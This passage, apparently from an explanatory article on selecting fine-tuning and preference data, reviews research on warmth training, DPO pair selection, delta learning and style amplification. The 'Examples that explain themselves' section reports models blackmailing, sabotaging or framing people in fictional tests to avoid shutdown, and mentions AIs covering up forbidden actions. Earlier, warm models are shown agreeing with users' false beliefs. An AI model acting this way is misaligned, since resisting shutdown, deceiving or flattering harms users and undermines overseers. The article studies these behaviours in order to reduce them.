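| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably describes the worse conditions, since the average increase on plain questions is 7.4 points. Even that smaller increase is a lot for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

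Most standard tests would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school maths, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

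The best evidence that warmth caused the errors comes from a second set of rewrites in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and without emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on these, and the effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) say they made the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If GPT-4o had introduced factual errors while adding warmth, many of them should have remained in the cold set, so bad facts in the training data are an unlikely explanation.

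"Warm" had a fairly extreme meaning here. GPT-4o was instructed to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, reassuring them and validating their feelings. Milder friendliness might reduce accuracy less. The models date from 2024, and large developers may balance warmth and accuracy better than this simple fine-tuning did. Even so, the experiment is a warning for anyone choosing exemplary conversations, because a reviewer could read any of the warm responses, find the facts correct and the tone kind, and approve it.

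One possible explanation is that people who sound warm in writing also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the tone also learns the avoidance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses, though they haven't tested whether this works. The invented plan would then include some conversations in which the upset user is also wrong about how to save the plant.

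### Examples that explain themselves

Kutasov and colleagues worked on a more serious failure. In earlier tests by Anthropic, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Their 2026 experiments used three such scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

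The researchers first had Claude generate thousands of similar scenarios and used an LLM judge to keep only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 of these barely helped. They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to think carefully about the role of AI. They deleted those instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both datasets, but it explained its ethical reasoning more often in the new one.

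| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice conversations in the last row are very different from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to name a number, explains why the people responsible should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

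Revising the responses mattered as well as choosing the right topic. Claude drafted each response with instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It then reread the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. When they skipped the rewrite of the users' prompts, it was 2%, which was within the margin of error.

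Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some were invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving well, none of them specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) on these documents and then on ordinary chats. With enough documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described the AI's thoughts as it handled criticism or set boundaries, but the researchers don't know whether including those thoughts mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

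Their explanation for the gains is that Claude's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so in an unfamiliar situation with tools and a dramatic plot, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Misbehaviour was indeed higher when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

### Why examples close to the test can mislead

Training on scenarios like the test improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which covers many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in that audit, despite having far less data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't train on them. (The two released models differ in many other ways,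 so the experimental models are the better comparison.)

A likely reason is that the test-like scenarios share a plot. The assistant has a strong goal, something threatens it, and there is an unethical way out. A model can do well by learning to decline whenever that plot appears, which doesn't help with other kinds of temptation. The developer also loses a warning sign, because the test no longer indicates how the model behaves elsewhere.

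Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every new model since Opus 4.5, so those methods evidently didn't solve the general problem. Kutasov and colleagues had already said this, and most of their experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

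Related work outside Anthropic has had mixed results. OpenAI reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that reward traits such as truthfulness. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their machine-written data wasn't good enough to teach those models much, or that newer models had less room to improve.

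### Showing or explaining

Showing the behaviour is probably enough to teach format, length and tone, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that a hundred examples could teach a format. Kutasov and colleagues also consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one trick for getting around safety rules. Explanations are more useful when the right behaviour depends on judgement and the developer can't list every case.

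Suppose a user with yellowing basil insists on watering it again. A response could simply disagree by saying "I'd wait before watering." It could also explain why: "The soil is still soaked, so the roots are probably short of air, and more water would make that worse." Without the explanation, the model might learn little more than to say "wait" about basil. The explanation connects the disagreement to evidence, which the model could also do when a user is wrong about a medicine or a tax rule.

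If every exemplary response explains why it answers as it does, SFT will teach the model to justify all its answers, even to simple factual questions. A developer can limit explanations to the conversations that need them or, as Anthropic did, put some of the reasoning into documents, where it is less likely to affect the style of ordinary answers.

The developer can test whether the explanations work by leaving one situation from the plan, such as tasks with tools, out of a trial run. If behaviour in that situation improves anyway, the model has probably learned something general. If it doesn't, the developer has found a gap that good scores on the other situations would have hidden, and can put the missing conversations back before training the final model.

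## Choosing preference pairs

A preference pair can be useful even if both responses are mediocre, so developers need different rules for choosing pairs than for choosing exemplary conversations. The published rules contradict each other. Some researchers keep pairs in which one response is clearly better, while others keep near-ties or pairs with a moderate gap in quality. The disagreement starts with how DPO weights each pair.

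### How much each pair counts

For a single pair, DPO minimises this loss:

loss = −ln sigmoid(gap)

gap = β × [ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (w for "win") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "lose"). π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before DPO assigns to it. The developer sets β, often at 0.1, and a higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. β times each logarithm is called the implicit reward of that response, and the difference between the two rewards is the implicit reward gap.

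Suppose training has raised the log-probability of basil answer A, which gives advice, by 12 and lowered that of the gushing answer B by 8. With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × (12 + 8) = 2. Because A has about 30 tokens, a rise of 12 only requires each token to become about 1.5 times as likely, on average.

The derivative of the loss tells us how hard training pushes on a pair:

d(loss) / d(gap) = −(1 − sigmoid(gap)) = −sigmoid(−gap)

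By the chain rule, the gradient for the model's parameters is this number times the gradient of the gap. Each step therefore widens the gap, and sigmoid(−gap), the pair's weight, scales the gradient.

| Gap | Weight | State of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | Has already moved toward the chosen response |
| 0 | 0.50 | Has moved toward neither |
| −2 | 0.88 | Has moved toward the rejected response |

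When training begins, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every gap is 0 and every weight is 0.5. The weights spread out only as the model learns. Even a pair with a high weight changes the model little if its two responses are almost the same, because their gradients nearly cancel.

A gap of −2 may arise because B is the better answer and the model hasn't learned why, or because a rater clicked the wrong button and the model is right to favour A. DPO's formula doesn't distinguish the hard pair from the mislabelled one. It gives both a weight of 0.88, more than seven times the weight of a pair with a gap of 2.

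### Large gaps, small gaps or the middle

The best argument for keeping pairs with large score gaps is that their labels are more reliable. Meta's reward model for Llama 2, for instance, agreed with its raters far more often on clear pairs than on near-ties. The scores here come from raters or a separate reward model, so a pair can have a large gap and still be new to the model being trained, which means that clear pairs aren't necessarily easy for that model.

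The argument for small gaps is that the model has more left to learn from them. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a Llama model already trained with DPO to compute implicit gaps, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and trained a different model on them. The table gives that model's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, it scored 2.6.

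| Dataset | Lowest 10% of gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the selected tenth of the pairs matches training on the full dataset, but a random tenth comes within about a point of the selected one. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. Overall, these beat reward models trained on random pairs for all four datasets, but they did worse on reasoning questions for three of them. The reward model trained on selected Skywork pairs had 61% accuracy on reasoning, compared with 84% for one trained on all the Skywork pairs.

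Their theory also doesn't quite describe their method. They argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs because the weight peaks at 0.5 when the gap is 0, but the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the gap becomes negative. They set this aside because well-labelled data shouldn't contain negative gaps. However, they rank pairs by the signed gap, so the method selects any pair with a strongly negative gap first. In practice, the rule may select fewer near-ties than pairs on which the label and the scoring model disagree.

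Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured each pair's influence on the particular model they were training. As in LESS, they compared the pair's gradient with the average gradient on a validation set, which here consisted of other preference pairs. They split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third.

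Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence made the models worse at telling chosen responses from rejected ones in held-out pairs. Training on the third with the highest influence raised the average gap on those held-out pairs, but eventually raised the loss too, because a few gaps grew very large while many others shrank. Only the middle third steadily improved both the gap and the loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the validation labels are imperfect too, so training on the pairs that match them most closely can lead to overfitting.

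Measuring influence took almost ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with 1 billion parameters. They replaced it with two scores that together took five minutes. One is the implicit gap after brief training. The other is how much lower the pair's loss is for a copy of the model trained on the validation pairs. They kept pairs in the middle range on both scores. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the DPO model to its own SFT version on AlpacaEval.

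| Pairs used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| 64% from the middle range | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The 36% outside the middle range | 61.2% | 58.3% |

GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen, which fits the claim by Zhang and colleagues that a pair's value depends on the model. They also found that models from the same family selected more similar sets than models from different families. The advantage of their method is less uniform than it appears in the table. RS-DPO, an earlier method that builds pairs from the model's own responses, reached 74.1% with Qwen on the same test.

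### Pairs in which the rejected response scores higher

Mislabelled pairs may be common. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public preference datasets with one independent reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer reversals, perhaps because a syntax error is easier to spot than a weak explanation.

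Those 20% to 30% of labels are not necessarily all wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes and some pairs are so similar that either order is defensible. But if the model that computes the implicit gaps disagrees with the labels as often as this reward model did, the lowest 10% of gaps will all be negative, and the small-gap rule will select no near-ties.

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets and filtered them. They kept a pair if the prompt was good, the task wasn't very easy, and the chosen response scored above both the rejected one and its dataset's minimum score. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Finally, they added pairs for tasks where the filter had removed too many.

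| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, average of 14 tests | Qwen 2.5 7B, average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Filtered mixture, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| Plus 17,000 for maths and code | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Plus 3,000 for information and reasoning | 56.04 | 62.05 |

For Llama, filtering by quality and score accounted for 0.2 of the 2.1 points gained, and the filtered mixture did worse than TuluDPO on code and on following instructions. Most of the improvement came from restoring the balance of tasks. The last 3,000 pairs had prompts rated only average, which the original filter would have removed. The comparison is also between a mixture of five datasets and a single dataset, so some of the gain may come from the wider range of sources.

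Reward-model filters can do much more when the labels are poor. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, turned votes on internet forums into preference pairs. The answer with more net votes was the chosen response. They dropped pairs in which a large reward model scored the chosen answer lower, and trained a smaller reward model on the rest. These are its scores on three tests of reward models:

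| Training pairs | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Quora, filtered | 76.1 | 85.4 | 74.4 |
| StackExchange | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| StackExchange, filtered | 76.3 | 84.9 | 73.5 |

Filtering raised Quora to StackExchange's level but barely changed StackExchange. Wang and colleagues attribute this to StackExchange's stricter moderation, which makes its votes more reliable even before filtering. A developer should therefore test a filter on each source separately, because an average over both wouldn't show that the filter is nearly useless on one of them.

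Wang and colleagues also trained models on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had dropped. The model trained on the pairs where the votes most strongly contradicted the reward model's scores had an accuracy of 15.8% on RewardBench, which is far enough below chance to show that it had learned to prefer the answers the benchmark counts as worse. They conclude that the dropped votes are genuine preferences rather than noise, and that filtering just makes the new model copy the old reward model's preferences.

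The copying is a real concern, but the result doesn't show that the dropped votes are genuine. If every vote were a coin flip, the filter would keep the flips that matched the reward model and drop the rest. Training on the kept pairs would then teach the reward model's preferences, and training on the dropped pairs would teach the opposite, as in the experiment. The unfiltered pairs are better evidence that StackExchange votes carry information, because they gave 84.4%, where coin flips would give about 50%.

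For training a reward model on this data, having the two responses in the right order mattered far more than the size of the gap between them. Wang and colleagues divided the kept pairs into four bands, from nearly tied to far apart, and the resulting models all scored between 84.3% and 85.7% on RewardBench. The margin of votes had no consistent effect either. Models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes scored lower than the others on RewardBench but highest on RM-Bench.

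### Using pairs to judge prompts

A large gap in scores can also be a sign of a bad prompt. If a user pastes in half a film scene without a question, one response may continue the scene, another may review it and a third may ask what the user wants. The scores will vary widely, and the worst will be very low. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter based on this idea, called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP).

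For each of 20,000 WildChat prompts, they had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 responses, scored them with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. RIP then keeps a prompt only if it passes three tests:

1. The rejected response's score is above the median for all prompts.
2. The rejected response is longer than the median.
3. The gap between the two scores is below the median.

In total, 4,538 prompts (23%) passed all three tests. If the tests were unrelated, only 12.5% would have passed, but prompts that pass one test tend to pass the others. The table compares DPO on these prompts with DPO on other selections, including one made with IFD, the difficulty score for SFT examples.

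| Selection | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 |
| Large Llama model judges each prompt useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 |
| IFD on the chosen response | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 |
| Most words shared by the two responses | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 |

RIP is far ahead on AlpacaEval 2 but only half a point ahead of simple word overlap on Arena-Hard. Yu and colleagues report that RIP beat unfiltered prompts at every dataset size they tried, so the gain doesn't come from training on less data. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, RIP raised the Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. On HelpSteer2, where people had scored the responses, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6.

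The filters on the rejected response seem to remove most of the low-quality prompts. GPT-4 rated 31.6% of the original prompts as low in quality. Filtering on the gap alone reduced that to 26.5%, on the rejected response's length alone to 14.5%, and on its score alone to 7.9%, while combining all three filters reduced it to zero.

RIP also removed every prompt that GPT-4 had declined to answer on safety grounds (12.3% of the total), because the worst response to such a prompt tends to be short and low-scoring. Yu and colleagues present this as a benefit, and it does keep harmful requests out of the training set. But a model can't learn to refuse well from pairs that have been removed, so a developer who uses RIP would need separate data for refusals.

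Jin and colleagues later applied RIP to their pairs from real user chats, which rank a revised answer above the original, using fixed thresholds instead of medians. They kept a pair only if the rejected response had a score of at least −1 and a length of at least 1,878, and the gap between the two responses' scores was at most 1. They had already dropped revisions that scored below the original, so the remaining gaps ran from 0 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these gaps correspond to a predicted 50% to 73% chance of the revision being preferred. The filter therefore removed the revisions that most improved the reward model's score.

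The score thresholds apply only to the reward model that Jin and colleagues used, because another model's scores could have a completely different range. The length threshold would be risky for a general assistant, because a pair in which the two-sentence basil answer was the rejected response would fail it, whether it counts characters or tokens. Jin and colleagues' large gains from filtering came from the RIP thresholds and the check on revisions together, so we don't know what each threshold contributed.

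### Delta learning

All the rules so far discard some existing pairs. Delta learning instead creates pairs with a known difference. A stronger model writes every chosen response, a weaker one writes every rejected response, and nobody scores the responses. The Olmo 3 team made about half of its preference pairs this way.

The stronger model in a pair can be useful even if it is no better than the model being trained. Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The official recipe collects responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and has GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write the rejected responses. Neither was better than the model they were training, and generating the responses took about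 6% of the compute. The resulting model matched the official Tülu 3 on the average of 11 tests.

Suppose, for example, that the model in training scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 3 for wordiness. The larger writer scores 6 for accuracy and the smaller one 4, and both score 7 for wordiness. SFT on the larger writer's responses would pull the model down to 6 for accuracy and up to 7 for wordiness. In a preference pair, the writers' equal wordiness cancels out, leaving a two-point difference in accuracy. Training on the pair pushes the model towards greater accuracy, even though it is already more accurate than both writers.

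Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Even if two teachers are both misleading, the difference between the better and the worse one can still be a useful guide for training. They also tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B by pairing its responses with those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Training it to prefer its own responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's lowered it to 63.2. The effect is small, but the model improved even though every chosen response was one it could already write.

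Delta learning tolerates mislabelled pairs. The smaller model sometimes writes the better response, which the method still marks as rejected. These mistakes do little harm if they are scattered, because they partly cancel out while the overall difference between the two models' responses adds up. Any consistent difference adds up too, including unwanted ones, so the Olmo 3 pairs could pass on the larger model's sycophancy.

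Geng and colleagues varied the writers of the responses and found that the chosen responses could be slightly worse than the model's own, but not much worse. Above that level, the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses mattered most, and a larger difference was better.

### Where the rules conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the two gaps measure different things. RIP compares the best and worst of 64 responses by one model, so a large gap may mean that the prompt is unclear. In delta learning, a large gap means that one model writes better responses than the other across all prompts. A developer could use RIP to choose the prompts and delta learning to generate the responses, though RIP's medians would need adjusting because the rejected responses would now be deliberately weak.

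Studies conflict on whether to train on pairs with negative implicit gaps. Qi and colleagues select these pairs first. Zhang and colleagues drop the pairs with the lowest gaps, and they found that low-gap pairs tend to have low influence, and that low-influence pairs made their models worse. Reward-model filters also drop pairs with reversed scores. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured the gap at different stages. Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on the pairs in question, so a pair that still had a negative gap was one the model had failed to fit, which makes a wrong label more likely. Qi and colleagues used a finished model trained on other data, so their negative gaps may more often come from the model's own mistakes.

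The published results can't settle this, because the groups used different models and kept anywhere from 10% to 64% of the pairs. A fair comparison would use the same dataset, starting model and number of pairs for every rule. UltraFeedback is a natural choice, since both groups used it. The comparison would cover pairs with the most negative gaps, the gaps closest to 0, the middle range and the largest gaps, along with several random draws. It is essential to test the most negative gaps separately from those closest to 0, because the small-gap rule currently mixes them.

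The researchers should also deliberately introduce some labelling errors. Suppose they take 10,000 pairs whose labels experts have confirmed and swap the labels on 1,000. A random selection of 1,000 pairs would contain about 100 swapped ones. If the 1,000 pairs with the most negative gaps contain 600, selecting by that rule mostly picks out mistakes. If they contain 150, it mostly picks out hard pairs.

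Finally, experts could read a few thousand natural pairs with negative gaps and sort them into hard and mislabelled. If training on the hard pairs works better than training on the same number of random pairs, it would be worth paying people to check the labels of pairs with negative gaps. If it doesn't, developers can drop those pairs without reading them.

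## How selection amplifies a writing style

If raters slightly prefer one writing style, a single round of selection will make it slightly more common. But developers rarely stop at one round. They use the trained model to write the next pool of responses and select from that pool too, so a style that was already more common after the first round becomes more common again.

### The arithmetic of repeated picking

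Suppose 10% of a model's responses open with "Great question!" For each prompt, the developer generates two responses, keeps the one that a rater prefers and trains the next model on the kept responses. When only one response has the opening, the rater prefers it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 pairs, both responses have the opening in about 10, one has it in 180 and neither has it in 810. The developer keeps 10 + 0.6 × 180 = 118 responses with the opening, so its share rises from 10% to 11.8%.

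In general, if p is the share of responses with a trait and w is how often the trait wins a mixed pair, the share after one round is:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)

Here p² is the chance that both responses have the trait, and 2p(1 − p) is the chance that only one does. The table repeats the calculation from a starting share of 10%.

| Win rate in mixed pairs | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
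|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 10.9% | 23% | 44% |
| 60% | 11.8% | 43% | 85% |
| 70% | 13.6% | 85% | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the two responses are independent, that w stays the same in every round and on every topic, that the new model shows the trait as often as its training data does, and that the developer adds no other data. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some extent. In the heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, for instance, a model trained with SFT on answers with nine headings averaged almost 25 headings in its own answers.

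w will also be above 50% if responses with the trait happen to give better advice, even when raters have no preference for the trait itself.

### From one trait to any reward

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model generates K independent candidates, and a user picks candidate i with probability e^(r_i) divided by the sum of e^r over all K. The reward function r stays the same in every round. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, which leads to the equation above.

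The proof assumes that the retrained model matches the picked responses exactly, that rewards have an upper limit r*, and that the first model has some chance of getting arbitrarily close to this limit. The average of e^r then rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^(r*)

A 60% win rate corresponds to an e^r of 1.5 for responses with the opening and 1 for the others. When 10% of responses have the opening, the average e^r is 1.05. The theorem guarantees that this average rises by at least 0.0075, and it actually rises by 0.009.

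Over many rounds of selection, the average reward approaches its maximum and the variance of the reward falls to zero. Responses that earn less than the top reward eventually disappear. Responses that earn the top reward keep their original proportions to each other, provided the first model had a nonzero chance of reaching that reward exactly.

The opening spreads faster when there are more candidates to choose from. With a very large K, each round multiplies the odds of the opening by 1.5, which raises its share from 10% to more than 86% in ten rounds, compared with 43% for pairs. Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds produce the same result as RLHF with the penalty for moving away from the starting model set to 1/t. A company that fine-tunes only on its users' favourite responses is therefore doing a form of RLHF, with a penalty that weakens every round.

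The outcome changes if the developer mixes in reference data, meaning data from a fixed source that the selection doesn't affect, such as text by human writers. If picked responses make up a share m of the training data, and the trait has a constant share p_ref in the rest, the formula becomes:

p′ = m[p + p(1 − p)(2w − 1)] + (1 − m)p_ref

With a 60% win rate and a p_ref of 10%, the trait eventually settles at these levels:

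| Reference data in each round | Final share of the trait |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 12% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up above its starting level when the training data includes reference data. They also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the reference data. This limit applies only if picked responses make up less than half of the training data when users choose between two candidates, or less than a quarter when they choose among four.

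An experiment with an image generator and ten classes of picture illustrates the theory. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the generator produced almost nothing but planes within ten rounds. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned to the picture. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the mix of classes still became more and more uneven, presumably because the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even while the average reward rose.

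### Shifting tastes and shared data

People may come to like what a model keeps showing them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' preferences drift toward the model's average output after every round. They prove that, without reference data, the system can end up producing only one kind of output, which can be any kind that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. With enough reference data, the system has only one possible end point, whatever users preferred at the start.

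In the main experiment, simulated users who initially preferred planes raised the share of planes in the output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats filled the output with cats. When reference data made up 90% of each round, the classes stayed close to even in both cases.

Shifting tastes probably contributed little to this result. Preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and the users favoured planes or cats from the start, so picking with fixed preferences would have had much the same effect. The proof also requires far more reference data than the experiment needed. With the experiment's settings, it covers only mixtures in which fewer than about one image in ten billion comes from the users' picks, while the experiment was stable at one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bound assumes the worst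 case.

Developers also train on output from each other's models, as the Olmo 3 team did for its preference pairs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators partly on each other's pictures. One had simulated users who preferred warm colours, and the other had simulated users who preferred cool ones. The researchers then raised the share of user-picked pictures in the warm generator's data from 50% to 60%. This raised its own users' reward if no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the other generator. Above 30%, adding picked pictures lowered the reward, because the extra data contained more of the conflicting preference.

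The evidence for this reversal comes from images and simple simulations. In a test with two small language models, one for summarising and one for paraphrasing, training on each other's data barely changed either model's score on its own task.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a verbal habit spread through a commercial model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, including two that a safety researcher had noticed, and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors, and the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

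Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to one setting. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the instructions for "Nerdy" told the model to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

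The instructions partly explain this, but they don't mention goblins. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same task from reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (This is a share of datasets and not a win rate, so it can't serve as w in the formula.)

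OpenAI applied that reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions as in responses with them. If mentions double in both, the responses without the instructions still mention goblins far less often, but those responses make up most of what ChatGPT writes.

OpenAI then reused some of the model's responses for SFT. It later searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins, and it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics. The company describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and the new responses are used in the next round of SFT.

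OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy mode. OpenAI then added an instruction against using these words to its coding tool, Codex.

The comparison of rewards is good evidence for how the habit began. The evidence that SFT then reinforced it is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples. The increase outside Nerdy mode during reinforcement learning shows that the habit could spread without SFT reinforcing it.

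### Length, lists and jargon

Extra length is less noticeable than a mention of a goblin, but selecting for it affects far more responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 human comparisons for Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones in the three English parts of the dataset, and 4% longer in the multilingual part. The researchers trained one reward model on the English data and another on the multilingual data, and used each to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning. The table gives the results on the WildBench test.

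| Model | Characters per answer | Headings per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,790 | 0.6 | 52.5 |
| With the English reward model | 13,133 | 9.7 | 60.0 |
| With the multilingual reward model | 3,607 | 1.0 | 55.5 |

Answers more than tripled in length, although no part of the data had a length difference above 19%. The picking formula doesn't account for this, because it describes a trait that a response either has or lacks, while length can keep increasing. Wang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning lets the model keep pursuing reward with answers longer than any in the reward model's training data.

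One prompt was a request for a folk tune in a simple text notation. The original model wrote a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it also added a guide to the notation, software suggestions and five tips for composers. Wang and colleagues defend such answers as useful to beginners, who can skip what they don't need. That may be true for the folk tune, but adding so much material is a poor default for a question about yellowing basil.

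The English reward model also sometimes scored a long incorrect answer above a short correct one. It scored the correct answer higher 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was long. For the multilingual reward model, the rate fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Headings follow the pattern less closely. Preferred responses in the multilingual data had more than three times as many headings as rejected ones, a wider relative gap than in any of the English parts, but training with the reward model trained on this data added few headings. A developer who counts features in the preference data can therefore learn which habits could grow, but can't predict how much they will.

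These experiments don't separate style from content, since a longer answer may include more useful advice. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, vaguer or more flattering. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority preference with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

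The reward models mostly agreed with people about lists, which both strongly preferred. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the response with a list won 65.5% of the pairs in which the other had none. At that win rate, the formula gives an increase from 10% to 68% in the share of responses with lists after ten rounds. A style can therefore crowd out the alternatives even when the reward model copies people's preferences accurately.

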